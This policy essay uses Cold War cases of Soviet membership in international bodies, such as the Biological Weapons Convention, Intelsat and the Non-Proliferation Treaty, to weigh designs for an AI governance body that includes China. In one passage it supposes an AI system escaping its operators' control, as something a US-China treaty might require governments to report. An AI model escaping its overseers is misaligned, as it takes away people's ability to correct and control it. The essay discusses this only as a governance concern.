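What Moscow stood to lose by joining, compared with what it stood to lose by staying out, accounts for more of the cases in the table than any other single explanation. But this explanation is almost circular if the only evidence for it is that Moscow joined. Instructions written before a decision are better evidence. In 1944, for example, Soviet officials recorded their doubts about the Fund's economic value and their objections to its rules on gold and data.

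### Little intrusion, and a treaty that Moscow broke

In 1946 the Soviet Union refused to let foreigners manage its nuclear plants, but in 1957 it joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had no right to inspect them. This contrast is the best evidence that rivals accept institutions that intrude little. But the Biological Weapons Convention also had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale.

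The United States announced in November 1969 that it would end its biological weapons programme. Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty to cover chemical weapons too, but dropped this demand in March 1971. The American and Soviet co-chairs of the Geneva disarmament committee then worked out a text, as they had for the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

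On 5 August 1971 the two sides submitted separate but identical drafts. According to Tuzmukhamedov's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, the General Assembly approved the convention that December by 110 votes to none, with one abstention. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. For instance, a laboratory may keep a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine, but a government may not store tons of it for bombs. Leitenberg (2014) notes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site verification.

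A member that suspects a violation can consult the other members or complain to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Other arms treaties of the period had some means of checking compliance. IAEA inspectors supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and satellite images could be used to count missile silos. But satellite images do not show whether a factory is making a vaccine or a weapon.

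Leitenberg writes that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971. It eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, many of them under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. At least seven or eight production plants were kept ready for a major war, and together they could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and the systems to deliver them.

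A history from CSWMD, an American defence research centre, traces the expansion partly to the weakness of Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind after Stalin and Khrushchev backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected modern genetics. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov saw weapons as a way to get money for new genetic engineering techniques. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

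American deception might also have made Moscow suspicious. After November 1969, US agencies used a double agent to suggest that the United States still had a secret biological weapons programme. Officials stopped the operation by mid-1971. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception did not influence the Soviet decision to violate the convention. The Central Committee documents available to him begin only in 1986, so they cannot settle the question.

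A defector, rather than an inspector, exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. The director of a Soviet weapons laboratory fled to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme to British and American officials. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it but repeatedly denied it to Western leaders. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, and Russia agreed that September to give outsiders access to its military facilities. Talks on carrying out the agreement collapsed in 1996, and three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, according to Leitenberg. Russia denies having a biological weapons programme, but Western officials still have doubts, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

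Governments later tried and failed to add verification to the convention. Moscow's secrecy was one obstacle. Another was that the United States rejected one proposed method because it might expose companies' confidential information, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024).

The convention does as well as the Non-Proliferation Treaty on survival and membership, but it failed to restrain one of its two main drafters. The difference fits McDonnell's condition on cheating, although he did not study the case. It also reflects Soviet aims, since Soviet leaders had no plans to give nuclear weapons to other countries but some of them wanted biological weapons. Tougher terms might have kept Moscow out. The convention at least gave the United States and Britain a legal basis for demanding in 1990 that Moscow close its biological weapons programme.

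### Start small, then widen?

The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1998 that large institutions achieve more if they begin with a few committed members and admit others later. Gilligan's *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) illustrates their reasoning with eleven countries that share polluted water, ranked from the one that wants the strictest pollution limit to the one that wants the loosest. If all eleven vote on a single limit, the sixth country's preference wins because it is in the middle. If only the five strictest countries start the institution, the third country's preference wins, so the limit is stricter. The five can later admit others that have become willing to accept it.

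Gilligan replies that the trade-off arises only if every member must follow the same limit. If members can promise different cuts, a reluctant country can join with a small promise without weakening the others' promises. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, did not require all members to reach the same level of emissions.

Trade institutions offer some evidence for starting small. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* found that GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, were most effective when they had the fewest members. But later members may have differed from earlier ones in other ways, so the pattern does not prove that their entry caused the decline.

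Giving members different duties can make it possible to include a rival, as the nuclear agreements did. The Soviet Union could co-found the Non-Proliferation Treaty without accepting inspectors or weakening West Germany's duty to accept them. But this created a permanent inequality that other countries resented. In the International Monetary Fund, by contrast, all members had to disclose the same economic data, so an exception for the Soviet Union would have made the rule harder to enforce on others.

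A small group can also include rivals. The Soviet Union and six other exporters founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group because they shared an interest in limiting sales of dangerous technology.

Clubs of Western countries did admit other countries later, but the IMF admitted Russia only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. ICAO and UNESCO admitted the Soviet Union during the Cold War because their rules let it join without existing members' consent. A club that intends to admit a rival later therefore needs to include a right to join without that consent in its founding treaty.

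### Would they have cooperated anyway?

The evidence that Soviet membership helped an institution has a selection problem, because governments usually co-found only institutions whose work they already want. If such an institution lasts, it may be because the rivals' interests were compatible from the start, and including both may have added little.

*Who Joins the Club?* (Davis, 2025) finds a similar problem in more than 200 economic organizations, where countries are more likely to belong together if they are allies or vote alike in the UN. Many organizations have deliberately vague entry rules, which let members admit friends quickly and set harder terms for rivals. *The forces of attraction* (Davis and Pratt, 2020) also finds that states welcome or exclude others according to how similar their foreign policies are.

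This pattern may arise because countries apply mainly to organizations that their friends belong to, or because members turn rivals away. Stone points out that researchers can separate the two causes for the World Trade Organization, because they know when countries applied and when they joined. Alliances predict both steps. For most other organizations, researchers know only who joined. A country may also decide not to apply because it expects a refusal.

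In the Soviet cases, Western founders more often set terms that discouraged Moscow from joining, as with Intelsat, than rejected it outright. Davis's findings fit the IMF and GATT well, but her theory explains less about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose two main drafters led opposing alliances.

Intelsat and Inmarsat both ran communications satellites, but Moscow joined only Inmarsat, which offered it a substantial share. Because the subject was the same, this suggests that the terms influenced Moscow's decision, although other conditions had also changed by 1976. Both organizations provided a lasting service, so the comparison does not show that Soviet membership made Inmarsat more durable.

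The WHO took up smallpox eradication only after the Soviet Union returned and proposed it. This change within one institution is stronger evidence that Soviet membership affected the work than a comparison between different institutions would be, although the campaign also needed American support.

The Soviet boycott of the Security Council in 1950 is also useful evidence, because its cause was unrelated to Korea. Moscow was protesting over China's seat, and its absence let the Council approve military help for South Korea. Moscow could have ended the boycott sooner, so this was not a perfect experiment, but it shows that the rival's presence can change what an institution is able to do.

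Researchers could also study what a rival does after it gets what it originally wanted. By the end of 1970 West Germany had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted Europe's existing frontiers, which eased Moscow's main fear, yet the Soviet Union kept supporting the treaty. Soviet records from the following years could show whether membership had changed what officials wanted or whether they just feared that other countries would build nuclear weapons.

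## What does the record suggest for an AI body with China?

No treaty organization devoted to AI has both the United States and China as members. The Cold War cases offer at least five designs for an AI body: a treaty that the two countries write together and then open to others, a Western draft that China helps negotiate before it is final, an organization founded without China that reserves a place for it, a body set up to counter China, and a consensus forum without binding rules. All five would need to be adapted for AI.

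### Three initiatives in 2026

Countries have already joined China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that eight countries joined the 29 founding members soon after the signing in July. Five of the eight, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). No Western or strongly Western-aligned country is a member, and India's World reports that none is expected to join.

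A Council makes WAICO's decisions, and the organization's first priorities are training, technology and joint research for developing countries. Experts disagree about its purpose. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 describes it as part of a Chinese strategy of building parallel institutions. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, sees it mostly as a framework for projects China was already running with individual countries. Her reading fits the plans announced so far, such as training seminars and a weather-warning system. But Caster is right that training officials can spread China's approach without binding rules.

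The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, is a declaration rather than a treaty. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The signers promise a common framework for evaluating the most capable AI models and agree to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that neither the United States nor China signed, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

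Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments for a global framework within a year. He told the Security Council that the framework meant common baselines for frontier systems, common methods of verifying risks, and independent oversight (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He did not say who should write the first draft.

WAICO partly reverses the Cold War positions, because China and its partners wrote the rules and the United States would have to accede to them. The founding agreement lets any state join, although the Washington Examiner opinion article *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) complains that China left the United States out. A state that is free to join may still find the terms unacceptable, as Moscow did with Intelsat.

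### A text by two governments

Washington and Beijing could agree on a short treaty between themselves and then open it to others, as the superpowers did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024 President Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden publicly agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. A treaty could start by making that agreement binding and add, for example, a duty to warn the other government when an AI system escapes its operators' control.

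The case for this design is that the United States and China lead the development of AI, so a rule that left out either one would miss many of the most capable models. The design also suits dangers from third parties, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon. And it can be quick, as when the Americans and Soviets agreed on the Outer Space Treaty seven months after President Johnson proposed it.

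China has shown some interest in limiting such dangers. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese leaders and scientists, including Xi's call in July 2026 to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". It also notes that China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and that China set up its own AI safety institute in 2025.

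The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, chose these Chinese statements because they were encouraging. Several come from scientists who do not speak for the government. The best evidence of what the Soviet Union would accept was its private instructions to negotiators, and its speeches were a poor guide. The Chinese statements make talks worth trying, but they do not show which limits Beijing would accept on its own AI.

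The main objection to a two-power text is that every other country would have to accept it. China denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty on these grounds. It now presents itself as a champion of developing countries, so it would have trouble explaining a private deal with Washington to WAICO's other members. Guterres welcomed WAICO by saying, "Every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). A two-power text would probably have to offer other countries something, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did by recognizing a right to civilian nuclear technology.

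Helping to write a treaty also does not guarantee that a country will comply with it. The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it, so the two governments would do best to begin with promises they already want to keep.

### A Western draft that China can still change

The IAEA's statute began as a Western draft, and the Soviet Union joined the negotiations in time to amend it. To take the same approach with AI, a group of governments would draft rules for testing frontier models and bring China in while the text could still be changed. The evaluation framework promised in the Paris Call could become such a draft. Inviting China to sign the Paris Call itself would be different, because that text is already finished.

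This approach lets governments start without waiting for Beijing. The Soviet Union stopped holding out in 1955, partly because the agency was going ahead anyway, and it stayed a member after joining. The approach would also give Chinese negotiators a concrete text to criticize, which is often easier than agreeing on general aims.

But the United States led the drafting in 1955 and had nuclear material and technology that other countries wanted. The United States has not signed the Paris Call, and six governments without Washington can hardly make Beijing worry about being left out. China also has its own organization to develop.

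Moscow could easily accept the IAEA's terms because the agency had no right to inspect Soviet plants. An AI agency on similar terms might compare testing methods and help other countries evaluate models, while the United States and China tested their own models. That would fall well short of the verification Guterres wants, but it could become useful later, as the IAEA's inspections did once both superpowers feared that more countries would get nuclear weapons.

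### A club with an open seat

In a Forethought study, Rose Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill propose the satellite consortium Intelsat as a model for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can match the best human experts at almost any intellectual work of economic value. Intelsat took only two years to found because the United States negotiated with a small group and left the permanent rules for later. The United States avoided the UN partly because it feared that Moscow would delay the talks and that developing countries would want one vote each.

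Hadshar and MacAskill think an arrangement like Intelsat could give Washington primary control and its allies real influence. They claim only that Intelsat is a feasible model if governments build AGI together, not that governments should do so. They concede that including China could reduce the race to build AGI and the risk of war.

MacAskill sets out a detailed plan, which he calls tentative, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project.

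MacAskill's proposal would let China join later but not as a founder, because he presumes that Washington would not accept it as one. He leaves Taiwan off the list of founders, despite its importance to chipmaking, to make it easier for China to join. Countries that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would get cheap, restricted access to the project's AI and a share of the equity. Those that kept training them would lose access to AI-related trade.

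The plan's main strength is that Washington might accept it. The founders could also begin before settling anything with Beijing, and they would control much of the equipment needed to make advanced chips. Allies would have more bargaining power than they had in 1964, when the United States did not depend on them for satellite technology.

Yet the history of Intelsat supports this plan less than it first appears to, because Intelsat could succeed while the Soviet Union launched its own satellites. MacAskill wants at least a temporary monopoly on AGI, so his project would fail in one of its main aims if China kept training frontier models. Beijing would have to give up an independent capability that it considers vital in return for a minority stake in an American-led project, and Moscow turned down Intelsat when much less was at stake.

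### What would China's vote be?

Intelsat distributed votes according to expected use of the satellites. Computing power is a reasonable equivalent for AI, because developers need it to train and run models. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the AI supercomputers they could identify, China about 15 percent, and the rest of the world about 10 percent.

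If votes followed these shares, China would have 15 percent, thirty times the 0.5 percent once available to Moscow.

| Rules | American votes | Rival's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | 61 percent | 0.5 percent (Soviet Union, if it had joined) |
| AI body, votes by computing share | 75 percent | 15 percent (China) |
| The same body, with American votes capped at 40 percent | 40 percent | 36 percent (China) |
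| MacAskill's plan | 52 percent | About 23 percent at most (China) |

With 15 percent of the votes, China could block important decisions under Intelsat's rule. The United States would need another 12.5 percent to pass one, and all the other members together would have only 10 percent. Where the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days, the other members could supply the votes, and China could only delay the decision.

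Intelsat's later cap on American votes would help China even more. It would limit the United States to 40 percent and leave 60 percent for the other members. If they divided that share in proportion to their computing power, China would get 36 percent of all votes, which the United States would be very unlikely to accept.

Under MacAskill's plan, by contrast, China could buy at most the 23 percent of equity left for later members, aside from a small allocation to all cooperating countries. The nine founders would hold 67 percent, just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions, so China could not block a decision they agreed on.

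These figures are only an illustration. The estimate dates from early 2025, and the supercomputers on the list represented perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. If China's true share were 5 percent and the other countries had 20 percent, China would still have ten times Moscow's vote but could no longer block decisions.

Beijing would also have good reason to reject the formula. American export controls limit the chips that China can buy, so Washington could reduce China's votes by tightening the controls. Intelsat's formula, based on telephone traffic, put Moscow at a similar disadvantage. China might prefer to count researchers, or people using its models. Negotiators would also have to decide whether a data centre that an American company runs in Malaysia counts as American or Malaysian.

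### Denying China the chips

A body aimed at China would follow the example of COCOM. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), a paper from the American think tank National Institute for Public Policy, argues for restricting China instead of negotiating with it.

They expect Beijing to cheat. They argue that American law would make companies in the United States obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also think China favours limits because it is behind and rules that slowed everyone else would help it catch up. They want the United States and its allies to withhold chips, chipmaking equipment, cloud computing and expertise from China. They think the Western advantage in these inputs could last close to ten years with good policies.

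Part of the Cold War record supports export controls. COCOM probably delayed the Soviet Union most in computers, where a few Western companies had a large lead, and similarly few companies now make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Export controls also don't depend on the rival's honesty, which matters because the Biological Weapons Convention showed how much a government can hide when nobody has a right to inspect.

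Moscow broke the ban on biological weapons but never gave nuclear weapons to its allies, so cheating was not the general pattern that Dodge and Hochberg take it to be. The record suggests asking whether a government still wants what a treaty forbids, and whether others could catch it cheating.

Their argument about verification also creates a problem for their policy. They say inspectors cannot usefully count computing time or trained models, yet they want governments to keep chips out of China. They report that Singapore charged three men in 2025 with misrepresenting where servers containing restricted chips were going, and that Chinese organizations sought access to such chips through cloud services. If governments can track chips well enough to deny them to China, they could use some of the same methods to check an agreed limit. If governments cannot, chips will get past the export controls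 too. Tracking would not show what a chip was used for, so it could verify only some kinds of promise.

A new COCOM would also do nothing to make Chinese AI safer, and it would give China more reason to build its own chips. But governments can combine controls with cooperation. In 1975 the Soviet Union joined the United States in restricting nuclear exports while COCOM restricted sales to the Soviet Union. Chip controls might therefore coexist with an agreement on a narrow common danger, though Beijing would probably ask for some relief from the controls in return.

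### A forum that binds nobody

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance already gives the United States and China a place to talk. All 193 member states met for its first session in Geneva in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In September, ministers from the Group of 20 large economies, including China, agreed on a statement about emerging technologies. Governments could turn such meetings into a more permanent forum with agreed principles and regular reviews, as they did after Helsinki.

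The United States and China could join a forum like this without giving up much, and smaller countries would have a voice. Political commitments can also be strict. The 1986 Stockholm agreement was not a treaty, yet it required governments to admit military inspectors within 36 hours. A comparable AI commitment could require a government to answer questions about a serious incident within a few days.

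The weakness is that a government could stop cooperating without breaking any law, and under a consensus rule it could also block new work. The Stockholm rules worked because Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy. Helsinki also rested on a trade of commitments on borders for commitments on human rights. An AI forum that asks China for openness about its most capable models needs to offer something in return, such as access to foreign technology or a larger part in writing standards. Without such a trade, members may agree only on language that changes nobody's behaviour.

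*Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a paper from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, recommends cooperating in specific areas instead of trying to agree on broad principles. It draws on 714 policy documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO. China does not belong to the OECD or NATO, so the documents are weak evidence of what it would accept. But the advice fits the Soviet record, since the Cold War rivals cooperated best on limited tasks such as eradicating smallpox and handling distress calls at sea.

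### A larger rival with more to offer

China is a much more important economic partner than the Soviet Union was. Its core AI industries were worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan, about $175 billion, in 2025, according to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Chinese companies also release many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The economist Alicia García Herrero, writing for CEIAS, says some now approach the quality of the best American models at a fraction of the price.

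The International Monetary Fund and Intelsat did their work without Moscow, but an AI safety body without China would have no say over Chinese models that people use around the world. COCOM is also a weaker precedent for AI, because American allies have closer trade ties with China than they had with the Soviet Union and would lose more by restricting it.

China is also better placed than the Soviet Union was to build a parallel institution. Intersputnik began with nine members and never seriously competed with Intelsat, whereas WAICO had 37 within weeks. This comparison slightly overstates WAICO's strength, because joining requires little and SESEC notes that most members have limited technology of their own. They may want Chinese training and cheap models without wanting Chinese rules, just as many countries used UNESCO's services without following either superpower.

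### Private companies and secret models

Governments developed much of the early satellite technology and all of the first nuclear weapons. Hadshar and MacAskill point out that private companies lead AI development and own almost all the advanced chips. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore depend on what each government could make its companies do. This makes the Non-Proliferation Treaty a weaker precedent, because governments could keep its central promises by controlling their own weapons.

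Inmarsat is a more useful precedent because it let an American company and a Soviet state enterprise take part under the same rules. Inspection would be harder to arrange. Fear of exposing companies' secrets helped prevent verification of the Biological Weapons Convention. An AI company's most valuable secret may be its trained model, and American officials would worry about showing it to Chinese inspectors.

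### How much time is there?

Guterres has asked for a framework in one year. The historian Röhrlich points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments needed more than a decade after the Second World War to build the first international nuclear authority. If AI negotiations move that slowly, the rules they produce could cover systems that are no longer in use.

The pace of AI development strengthens the case for narrow texts and temporary agreements. MacAskill's plan, for example, would replace its first rules within five years of AGI's arrival, and by 2045 at the latest. The pace also weakens the case for waiting until relations improve, or for starting with a small group of countries and admitting China decades later. The Soviet Union joined the International Civil Aviation Organization 26 years after the Chicago conference, and little had gone wrong in the meantime,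 but nobody can count on such a long delay going as well with AI.

Temporary terms may be harder to agree on than they were in 1964. Intelsat's European members accepted unfavorable terms partly because everyone expected the American lead to shrink before the renegotiation. If the leading country in AI expects its advantage to grow, it has less reason to promise to renegotiate later, and other countries have less reason to believe it would.

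### Counting what can be copied

Critics of the nuclear analogy often point out that inspectors can weigh uranium, whereas a trained AI model is a file that someone can copy, and the same model can draft a contract or help plan a cyberattack. But Röhrlich warns against exaggerating how clear the nuclear rules were. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disagreement about where peaceful use ended, and governments had to negotiate that line. They also adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

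Röhrlich is right that a technology does not need a natural dividing line before governments can regulate it, but AI models differ seriously from nuclear material because they can be copied. The IAEA's statute lets the agency recall nuclear material from a country that breaks its commitments, but no agency can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it. This is another reason to be wary of promises that nobody can check, like those in the Biological Weapons Convention. It also favours rules on what inspectors can observe, such as large data centres, and on what developers must test before they release a model.

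### China's memory of exclusion

China mostly experienced these institutions from the outside. The People's Republic had no seat at the UN until 1971, could not join Intelsat in 1964 or the IAEA at its founding, and for several years faced tighter Western export controls than the Soviet Union did. Xi has spoken of preventing "new historical injustice in AI". PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarizes a Chinese institute's analysis that contrasts WAICO with American export controls and exclusive groups of countries.

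It is hard to tell how much this memory affects Chinese decisions. Talk of past injustice also helps Beijing win support from former colonies, and China would have commercial reasons to promote its models anyway. But Chinese leaders can readily cite the memory to oppose any text that others have already finished, which makes MacAskill's open seat less attractive and a place in the drafting more valuable.

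China eventually joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite its resentment, but that treaty let it keep its weapons and gave it the same status as the two drafters. MacAskill's plan calls for China to accept a lower status than the founders and to stop training its own frontier models.
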